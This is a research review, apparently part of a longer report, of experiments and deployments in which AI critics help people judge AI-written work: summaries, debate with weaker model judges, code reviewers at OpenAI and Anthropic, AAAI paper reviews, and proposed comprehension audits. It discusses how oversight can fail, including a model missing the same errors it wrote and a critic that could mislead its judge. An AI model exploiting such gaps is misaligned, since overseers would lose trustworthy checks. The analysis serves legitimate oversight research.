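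One of those reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three of them, and offered to provide a fuller list if the editors wanted one. Under the experiment's scoring, this reviewer missed at least five errors, but the review succeeded in practical terms because the editor needed only one fatal flaw to reject the paper.

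Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, so the published averages probably understate how many they noticed. The letter's argument doesn't excuse the reviewers who failed to recommend rejection, though, because they had every reason to mention biased randomization if they had seen it.

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures of one published article for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot all be true. Finding errors was the whole task, so the readers had no reason to stop early. Between them they found 39 discrepancies. Cole and colleagues concluded that discrepancies are hard to spot even when people know to look for them.

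Discrepancies are a promising target for a critic. Finding two numbers that contradict each other is hard, because a table of 60 numbers has 1,770 pairs and a reader can't compare them all. Once someone has put the two numbers side by side, anyone can confirm the contradiction.

### Training and checklists

A journal could train its reviewers before giving them a critic. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the *BMJ* trial, in which some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-taught package, and a control group got neither. Both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio. In their 2008 analysis, Schroter and colleagues call the effect on error detection slight.

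The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper contained nine major errors and deserved to be rejected, so the trial couldn't show whether training made reviewers better at telling bad papers from good ones or simply harsher. A test of agent critics that contains only failed runs has the same limitation.

A later review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers in total and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The trials' results were inconsistent and many participants dropped out, so a modest benefit remains possible. The review also reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a manuscript with training and 109 without. Untrained reviewers therefore spent about 40 minutes for each planted major error they reported.

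Telling people exactly what to look for may work better than general training. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test of an online tool that takes the reviewer through a standard checklist for reports of randomized trials. The researchers recruited 119 early-career scientists who had never reviewed such a report and gave each of them one manuscript. The scientists judged 6.39 of nine items correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process.

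The comparison favours the tool, because it covered the same kinds of item that the researchers scored, while ordinary reviewers also had other things to consider. Still, people with no experience of the task did better than the usual process once they knew which questions to answer. But they can't learn from a checklist which answer is wrong in a particular paper, and a critic is supposed to show them that.

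### Eight critiques beside a summary

OpenAI ran the earliest large test of whether model-written findings help people in this way. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticize such summaries. They then asked people to find the flaws in a summary, with or without the model's criticisms.

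Each person saw a passage of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and a summary of one aspect of it, and had to write as many criticisms as they could think of. With assistance, they also saw up to eight criticisms from the model. The researchers had removed duplicates, sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how helpful each would be, and displayed that estimate. People could click a button to adopt a criticism and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

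The model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others in good faith, and people wrote a third group with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Six people took part for each question, one for each combination of summary source and assistance, and none had seen the passage before.

People with assistance wrote about 50% more criticisms. When the model had written the summary, people working alone found something to criticize in 54% of cases and people with assistance in 78%. The average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Minor criticisms increased the most, but people also made more that they considered major or critical.

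These figures alone could mean that people had accepted false findings. The deliberately flawed summaries provided a better test, because their writers had recorded the flaw they planted in each one. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people with assistance 45%. The writers also judged whether each of the other criticisms was valid, with the following results.

| | Alone | With assistance |
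|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The people's precision hardly changed, which is reassuring because a long list of plausible criticisms could easily have lowered it. But we can infer from the figures that the number of invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Someone acting on these lists would have had more true findings, but also more false ones to check.

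Even with assistance, people missed the planted flaw more often than they found it. Saunders and colleagues note that some of the additional criticisms were fairly unimportant, and that the model's criticisms were much less helpful than human-written ones.

Two people comparing criticisms agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than two people comparing the summaries themselves. This fits poorly with the assumption behind using critics, that a finding is easier to judge than the work it describes. But the result may only reflect the task, because whether a summary should have mentioned something is partly a matter of taste, unlike whether a figure in a table is wrong.

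The researchers set no time limit and told people to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. People with assistance took slightly longer, mainly because they had more criticisms to write. They produced about 55% more valid criticisms in nearly the same time, so the critic clearly increased the amount of oversight these readers provided per hour.

But the readers set their own pace and were trying to be thorough. A person deciding whether to accept a summary usually wants to know whether it is good enough, and might stop after reading two of the eight criticisms. Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare summaries, which is closer to such a decision, but found that experiment harder to work with.

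### Flaws a model recognizes but doesn't explain

A judge sees only the flaws that the critic describes, and the models in these experiments detected more flaws than they could describe. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model choose between two of its own answers in two ways.

1. The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins.
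2. The model writes a criticism of each answer. A person decides whether each criticism is valid and how severe it is, and the answer with the less severe criticism wins.

On summaries, the first method chose better answers than the second, even though the second had the advantage of a person throwing out invalid criticisms. If the model could explain everything it recognized, the second method should choose at least as well as the first.

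The result varied by task. The first method also did better on a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy every condition in a list. The second did better on long addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text. In the addition task, a criticism only has to name the wrong digit, so the model can easily state almost any error it recognizes.

A model may judge an answer to be poor without detecting a flaw that anyone could explain. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize a summary's writer by their style, have learned that this person's summaries tend to be poor, and mark the summary down without having found anything wrong in it. Such a judgment is useful for ranking answers, but it gives a reviewer no error to report.

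A judge should not take a critic's failure to report errors as approval. A model that can't identify a specific error may still assign a substantial probability to there being one, and a tool could show that estimate next to the findings. The judge would then know to check the work more closely, but not which part to check.

### Sixteen hours of research

People can also check a model's answer themselves if they have time and an internet connection. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how well this works on questions outside people's expertise. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

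For every question, participants went through the same stages:

1. They gave the probability that each answer was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always.
3. Half of them also read six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its own answer.
4. They revised their probabilities.
5. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

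GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants' final answers were correct on 74% of questions without the guiding questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At twenty minutes per question, all 48 take 16 hours, while accepting every GPT-4 answer unread would have taken a few minutes and been just as accurate.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote of a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

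Bias is probably part of the explanation, but some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose a participant gives GPT-4's answer a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never contradict a right one. A participant who finds no contradiction should raise that probability to 81%, whether the answer is actually right or wrong. The mistake is to treat a search that was unlikely to expose an error as thorough. One participant admitted that the research had not brought them close to an answer, and sided with the AI because it is usually right.

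The research gave participants some information about whether GPT-4's answer was right, but usually not enough to change their verdict. By the end, they had moved towards the answer more strongly when it was right than when it was wrong.

The guiding questions may have failed because most of them were unhelpful. In the 12 cases where GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its questions would help a non-expert find the right answer, rising to 55% for those it had labelled high priority. Participants with guidance were no more suspicious of wrong answers than those without it, and they were less confident in right ones. In the first of two groups of recruits, guided participants did slightly worse on every main measure, but this didn't happen in the second.

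These questions are weak findings because, like "the consumption figure looks doubtful" in the case of the town's electricity report, they show readers where to search but not what is wrong. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the value of vague leads than of specific findings, which a reader could have tested in well under 20 minutes. The participants were also laypeople working on specialist questions, and Recchia and colleagues say that the results may not apply to expert judges or stronger methods.

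### Whether the judge adds anything

Accepting every answer is a harder baseline to beat than those most experiments use. Many debate experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is right half the time. A judge who always believes this consultant scores 50%, so almost any method that presents the other side looks good. In "open consultancy", the model argues for the answer it thinks is right. If it is right 75% of the time, so is a judge who always believes it. When they wrote their paper, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

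They also reanalysed the data from an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

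Longer conversations didn't necessarily do harm, since people presumably talk more about questions they find hard. But Recchia and colleagues point out that much of the gain could have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while a model gets 70% right both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Alone, the person scores 47.5% and the model 70%. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the pair scores 79%, which is better than either alone, even though the person hasn't examined any arguments. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%. The person still catches none of the model's errors on the questions they can't answer, which are the ones where oversight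 is needed.

That study's other questions were about long stories, and people had five minutes to answer, too little time to read the story. The simple strategy was of little use on these questions because hardly anyone could know the answer in advance. Recchia and colleagues also found no relationship between the length of a conversation and its success. The original result may be better evidence of real checking on these questions than on the factual ones.

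In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Others also read a short argument the model had written for each of the two answers. They were right 73% of the time, which is not reliably different from the model's score. Reading both arguments may have reduced the harm people did by intervening, but their oversight still didn't improve on the model's own answers.

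This fits a wider pattern in research on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task. When the people were better, the combination did better than either. A judge who can tell good findings from bad ones can use the critic's correct findings and discard its mistakes. Otherwise, the judge may do best to follow the critic, and can then be no more accurate than the critic is.

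### When the judge is a model

Researchers often replace the human judge with a weaker language model, which makes large experiments affordable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used only model judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. Under open consultancy, the judge saw only that model's answer and argument. Under debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer, and the two exchanged arguments over two rounds. In both cases, the judge also saw the whole problem and had to decide whether the answer was right.

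The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's score, in percentage points. The score is the average of the judge's F1 on right answers and its F1 on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the answer for itself, counting only cases where its verdict was correct.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
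|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped the first three judges and made no reliable difference to the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic typically gave the judge something concrete, such as an input on which the program fails. Replacing the critic with a second model that also argued for its own answer did not help in either of the two pairs of coding models tested.

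One of the gains depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved Qwen3.5-35B's unaided performance, so the gain from adding a critic fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic.

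The second condition is interesting because people may behave in the same way. But the experiment can't show that it matters independently of the first, because the two conditions always appeared together, there were only five pairs, and the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable. A judge that carefully tested a poor critic's claims would also have gained little.

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. Always accepting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well, which makes the judge's role less clear. Recchia and colleagues found the same for people who accepted GPT-4's answers. The judge's checking would matter more if a critic tried to mislead it. These critics had no incentive to, and their mistakes were usually to approve a bad answer rather than to invent a fault in a good one.

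When the judge also had to decide without the later rounds of argument, seeing only the answer and the critic's first statement, it reached the same verdict as with the full exchange 94% to 99% of the time in the pairs that benefited. The whole gain came from one independent critique, and the later rounds lengthened the record without improving the verdicts.

This result would be useful to a reader with little time if it holds for people, but it may not. A model reads the extra rounds in seconds and with the same attention it gives the rest, while a person might lose patience or forget the critic's first point. The tasks also had answers that a test could settle, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to work such as research plans, where a judge can't run a counterexample.

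### Judges in a hurry

These experiments mostly avoid the added difficulty of time pressure. Debate has done best in experiments where the judge couldn't see the text but the debaters could quote from it. Its advantage shrank when the judge could see the text, which suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence and less came from better checking. A hurried reader is somewhere between these two cases, because they have the full text but no time to read it.

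Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that arguments for the competing answers did not help people who had little time to answer hard questions about a text, even though the arguments quoted relevant passages. A second study that year, which added another turn of argument, had the same result. In these experiments, someone argued for each side, so the reader had to decide which argument to believe. Judging a critic's finding takes less work if it points to one checkable fact.

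Critiques made no significant difference in the 20-minute test of CriticGPT, but the critic was probably too weak to find the errors, so the test provides little evidence about how people use a good critic when time is short.

None of these comparisons varied the time while keeping the critic the same. Saunders and colleagues let everyone take as long as they liked and never showed more than eight criticisms. Recchia and colleagues allowed about 20 minutes and always showed six guiding questions. We can't tell from their results how many findings a reader with five minutes should see.

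Suppose a reader working alone has a 15% chance of finding the decisive error in five minutes and an 86% chance in an hour. A critic reports five findings, each of which takes five minutes to check. The decisive error has a 60% chance of being among them, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any position.

With an hour, the reader can check all five findings and search alone for the remaining 35 minutes. If the decisive error wasn't on the list, that search has a 69% chance of finding it. The overall chance of finding the error is about 88%, so the critic seems to add almost nothing. With five minutes, the reader can check only one finding, which has a 12% chance of being the decisive one, and would do slightly better to ignore the critic.

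If the critic puts the decisive error first whenever it has found it, the reader's chance is still 88% with an hour, but rises from 12% to 60% with five minutes. An experiment that gave everyone an hour would therefore show no effect from the order of the findings, even though order matters most when time is short.

Researchers could give the same flawed and sound outputs to people with 5, 15 or 60 minutes to review them, and show them no findings from the critic, the top finding or the full list. They would record whether each person made the right decision about the work, since counting errors would penalize a reviewer who found a fatal flaw and stopped. They should also record how often always believing the critic would have led to the right decision, because a reader who can't do better than that is spending time without improving the decision.

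## Deployed reviewers: what happens when findings reach working readers

Researchers running an experiment know where at least some of the errors are and can make sure that everyone reads the findings. Organizations that use AI reviewers have no known errors to check the findings against, and their readers are free to ignore the critic, so they mostly measure how readers respond, for example whether they edit their work after a comment.

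### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained its code reviewer as part of two coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It also reviews every change inside the company, where many engineers run it before submitting their work.

Most earlier automated review gave a model only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look correct and still break something in another file. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to all of a project's files and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The team considers CriticGPT, which OpenAI designed for simpler tasks, unsuitable for practical use.

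Further training aimed to reduce wrong and unimportant comments. In a test on recent changes to popular open-source projects, human raters found that GPT-5, given only the changed lines and default instructions, identified many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained model's comments were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. The team accepted some loss of recall in exchange because developers tend to bypass a noisy reviewer.

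The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of the reactions users leave on comments are positive.

### What an edit shows

An edit shows that the author thought a comment was worth acting on, but the comment may still be wrong. Making a harmless change can be quicker than arguing, especially when Codex makes the edit, as it often does. Authors also leave some correct comments unaddressed because the problem is minor or they plan to fix it later.

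We can't infer the reviewer's precision from the edit rate alone. Suppose the reviewer makes 100 comments and 80 are correct. If authors act on 55% of the correct comments and 10% of the false ones, they make 46 edits. If only 40 comments are correct, but authors act on 85% of those and 20% of the false ones, they also make 46 edits. For the same reason, we can't tell whether comments on Codex's code are less accurate than comments on human code or whether authors respond to them differently.

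The edit rate doesn't count missed errors. The reviewer makes no comment on 64% of the changes that Codex writes, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those contain serious errors. The company says that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which is relevant to missed errors, but it gives no figures and had no control group.

Trębacz and colleagues came closer to measuring recall by testing GPT-5.1-Codex on known problems that an earlier reviewer model had reported and people had confirmed. They varied how much computation the model could use to look for these problems. It found a large share of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the tokens that the coding model had spent writing the change. This supports the idea that finding a fault can take less computation than writing correct code. But a similar model had already found every problem in the test, so the result probably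 overstates the reviewer's recall on errors in general.

The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code at every budget, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same errors in both roles. Codex's remaining errors may also be harder to find. The team nevertheless considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, because its comments lead to edits at similar rates, and concludes that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened. The edit rate is poor evidence for that conclusion, because an error the model misses both when writing and when reviewing produces no comment and so leaves the rate unchanged.

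The team also warns that over-reliance is a serious risk, since developers could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. Suppose that 10 of every 100 Codex changes contain a serious error and that the reviewer comments on six of those 10. The other four would be among the 64 changes without comments. A clean review would therefore lower the chance of a serious error from 10% to about 6%, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

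### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announced a similar service. Code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year, and many changes were getting only a quick look. In the new service, several agents search each change for bugs, and the average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. According to the service's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, findings neither approve nor block a change, so a person still decides whether to accept it.

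In one of the company's examples, an engineer changed a single line in a live service, the kind of change that colleagues usually approve quickly. The critic warned that the change would stop users from logging in. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone. The error was easy to miss in the code but obvious once the critic had pointed it out, so the finding took little time to check.

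Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be much higher, because engineers may ignore a false finding without marking it. For example, if 20% of findings were false and engineers marked one in 25 of those, they would mark only 0.8% of all findings. An ignored comment counts as a failure in OpenAI's edit rate but as a success in Anthropic's measure, so two equally accurate reviewers could score about 50% on OpenAI's measure and 99% on Anthropic's.

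The number of findings rises with the size of the change. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, the reviewer reports something 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5 findings. On changes of fewer than 50 lines, it reports something 31% of the time, with an average of 0.5. The 0.5 average must include changes with no findings, because it is below one. If the 7.5 average does too, large changes with any findings have about nine on average. At the pace of the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues, checking nine findings would take almost an hour and a half. Ranking findings by severity, as the service does, matters most on large changes.

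The company also says that 54% of its changes now receive substantive review comments, up from 16%. It doesn't separate people's comments from the automated reviewer's, so the share could have risen even if engineers were reading less of the code themselves.

### An AI review for every conference paper

Scientific conferences have published more about what readers think of AI reviews. AAAI, an annual conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

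The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. All the reviews took less than a day. They cost under a dollar per paper, and OpenAI donated computing credits to cover this.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human reviews. They rated the reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. AI reviews did better than human ones on six, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), and worse on three. Respondents found that AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors (0.22) and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

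The table shows responses to four statements about the AI reviews. Only committee members responded to the last three.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The review was useful | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

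The last row is the most relevant to oversight but hard to interpret. Human reviewers may have already seen the most important problems, or they may have agreed with the AI's points but thought them too minor to matter. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether the reviews improved decisions. People also chose whether to respond, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to.

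The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others objected to nitpicking and to the effort of reading such long reviews. Biswas and colleagues say a length limit would easily reduce that effort. But a shorter review is better only if the system keeps the right findings, and respondents saw judging importance as its main weakness.

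A separate test shows that a review system can find important errors and then leave them out of its final review or fail to state them clearly. The researchers had a model plant 783 errors in published papers, and another model judged whether the reviews caught them. The full system caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. For errors related to a paper's significance, the stage dedicated to them caught 53%, but the final review caught only 45%.

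### Advice to human reviewers

An earlier trial at another AI conference, ICLR 2025, did have a control group. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) used a critic to examine the human reviews instead of the papers. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately sent them suggestions, which they could ignore.

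The researchers randomly divided papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews could receive feedback. Two models wrote suggestions, a third merged them, and a fourth removed those that were wrong, superficial or nitpicking. A fifth put the rest into a standard format, and the system sent them only if they passed four automatic checks. Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 18,946 received it, usually as three or four suggestions.

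Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison is slightly biased in favour of the feedback, because the system gave no feedback on reviews it judged good enough already. Even if reviewers updated none of the reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, the update rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

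Reviewers adopted fewer than 18% of all suggestions, according to a model that compared the reviews before and after. Among those who updated their reviews, people with fewer suggestions adopted a larger share of them. This may be because short lists get more attention, but the researchers didn't vary the number of suggestions at random. Reviewers who received many may have written worse initial reviews and been less willing to work on them.

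One published example shows why adopting a suggestion doesn't always improve a review. A reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question was more specific and the paper didn't answer it, but the reviewer may simply have wanted to keep a question that had turned out to be unnecessary.

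Two researchers who didn't know which version came first preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases, but the sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, though it also means more to read. Papers with at least one selected review were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

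The trial shows that automated suggestions can make expert reviewers state their criticisms more clearly. It provides much less evidence about whether those criticisms become more accurate. The system rarely challenged a reviewer's understanding of a paper, because each challenge required certainty about the mistake and a quoted passage that proved it.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had received the suggestions. Of these, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their reviews, but only 56.9% did. That 56.9% is about twice the update rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted people who took the feedback unusually seriously. Even they rated its usefulness at only 4.24 out of 7, which is not reliably different from neutral.

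Reviewers who left their reviews unchanged often said that the suggestions were redundant or dealt only with wording, and one cited laziness. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because their reviews needed less work or because they trusted their own judgment more. An organization that counts only revisions might therefore tune its critic to suit the least experienced readers.

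### When the work grows faster than the reading

These conferences kept their human reviewers, but at the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that people reviewed fell as the number of changes roughly tripled. AI had written about 90% of the changes by April 2026. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and each reviewer had about twice as many changes. If the median is a fair guide, the number of lines per reviewer rose to about three and a half times its earlier level.

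After adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers therefore seem to have taken these changes seriously when they did read them. Late in the study, the company began allowing some changes to merge with an AI review and automatic approval.

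Automatic approval gives the critic the final decision, so an error it misses goes straight into the product unless a test stops it. When a person decides, a false finding wastes some of their time, but they may still catch an error the critic missed.

He and colleagues also looked for harm by checking whether authors were more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They found no significant difference, but the check is rough because they couldn't match fixes to the files that the earlier change had touched. The number of reversed changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while the number of changes rose by a factor of 1.8, so a smaller proportion was reversed, but there were still more reversals to deal with.

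Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed changes to more than 2,000 projects from 224 organizations. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and 54% for other changes, both compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024.

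They think this may indicate reduced attention, but reviewers may have been working as hard as before with more code than they could keep up with. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code at the end of the period as at the start. If people had written the same total number of comments while the volume of code grew that much, comments per line would have fallen by about 65%. This explanation fits the other study, in which the number of commented reviews at the firm stayed flat.

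### Whether this counts as scalable oversight

OpenAI's reviewer is meant to help people check more AI-written code than they could read carefully, and it has been used on real changes every day since at least October 2025. It looks like a counterexample to Bodkin and colleagues' claim that nobody has documented a frontier AI laboratory using "such scalable oversight protocols" in production. Anthropic also runs its own reviewer on nearly every change.

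Whether OpenAI's reviewer counts depends on what "such" refers to, and Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions. The first, from 2016, concerns using limited human oversight to align models during training. The reviewer doesn't fit this well, because OpenAI deliberately separates the reviewer whose findings people read from the checks it uses in training. In the second, by Bowman and colleagues, the supervised systems may outperform people. The reviewer fits this better, although developers can understand many of its findings without help and mainly lack the time to look for them.

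"Protocols" may also mean formal methods such as debate. Neither company's documents describe its reviewers that way, so they aren't counterexamples if the claim is about such methods. But if scalable oversight includes critics, the claim is wrong, because both companies have documented using them.

Bodkin and colleagues also say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. This claim is harder to defend, because Trębacz and colleagues begin with that problem. A better objection to counting the reviewer as a success is that OpenAI has documented its use without measuring its effect on human decisions. OpenAI's published figures show that developers often act on the reviewer's comments, but not whether they reject more bad changes than they would without it, or whether they still understand the changes they approve.

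### Asking people to explain their work

The same paper proposes comprehension audits, which would test that understanding directly. An independent auditor would select a piece of research or engineering at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible would then have to explain it without help from AI. No one person would need to know everything, but someone would have to be able to explain each important part.

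Bodkin and colleagues compare the meeting to a thesis defence. The auditors first study the code and results without telling the contributors, then call the meeting at short notice so that nobody can cram. It might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask how the contributors designed the work, what the code does, why they made their choices and how they interpreted the results. Contributors don't have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already understands.

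The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. After a failure, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the responsible unit's right to release anything and could force it to withdraw earlier releases. Teams could appeal, and managers could not punish individuals for a poor result.

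The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share f of the company's work would fail and they pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If it did so only half the time, the first case would need 35 audits. Random sampling can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but it will probably miss the one poorly understood change that causes an accident.

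An audit can also miss an error that the people responsible believe is correct. In the report on the town's electricity use, an auditor would ask where the 4,800 megawatt-hour figure came from. A clerk who had read only the conclusion couldn't say, and the audit would expose that. A clerk who had opened the table but misread the column heading could explain the wrong number clearly and confidently. The auditor would catch the mistake only by checking the table too. People who understand a report are more likely to catch its errors, but auditing their understanding doesn't replace a critic.

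A reader has to understand the work to judge a critic's findings. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If developers can no longer check a finding, they can only accept or ignore it. Their edit rate might even rise, because people who can't judge a comment may find it safest to comply.

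Companies have reason to resist the audits, which would take up scarce experts' time and could delay a release while competitors moved ahead. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income might hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a review board to oversee the auditors, and see mandatory outside audits as the strongest protection. Such audits would need access similar to an employee's. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators that kind of access, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

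The proposal has no results yet. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading criteria immature and recommend a pilot at a frontier laboratory in which a poor grade would not stop any work.
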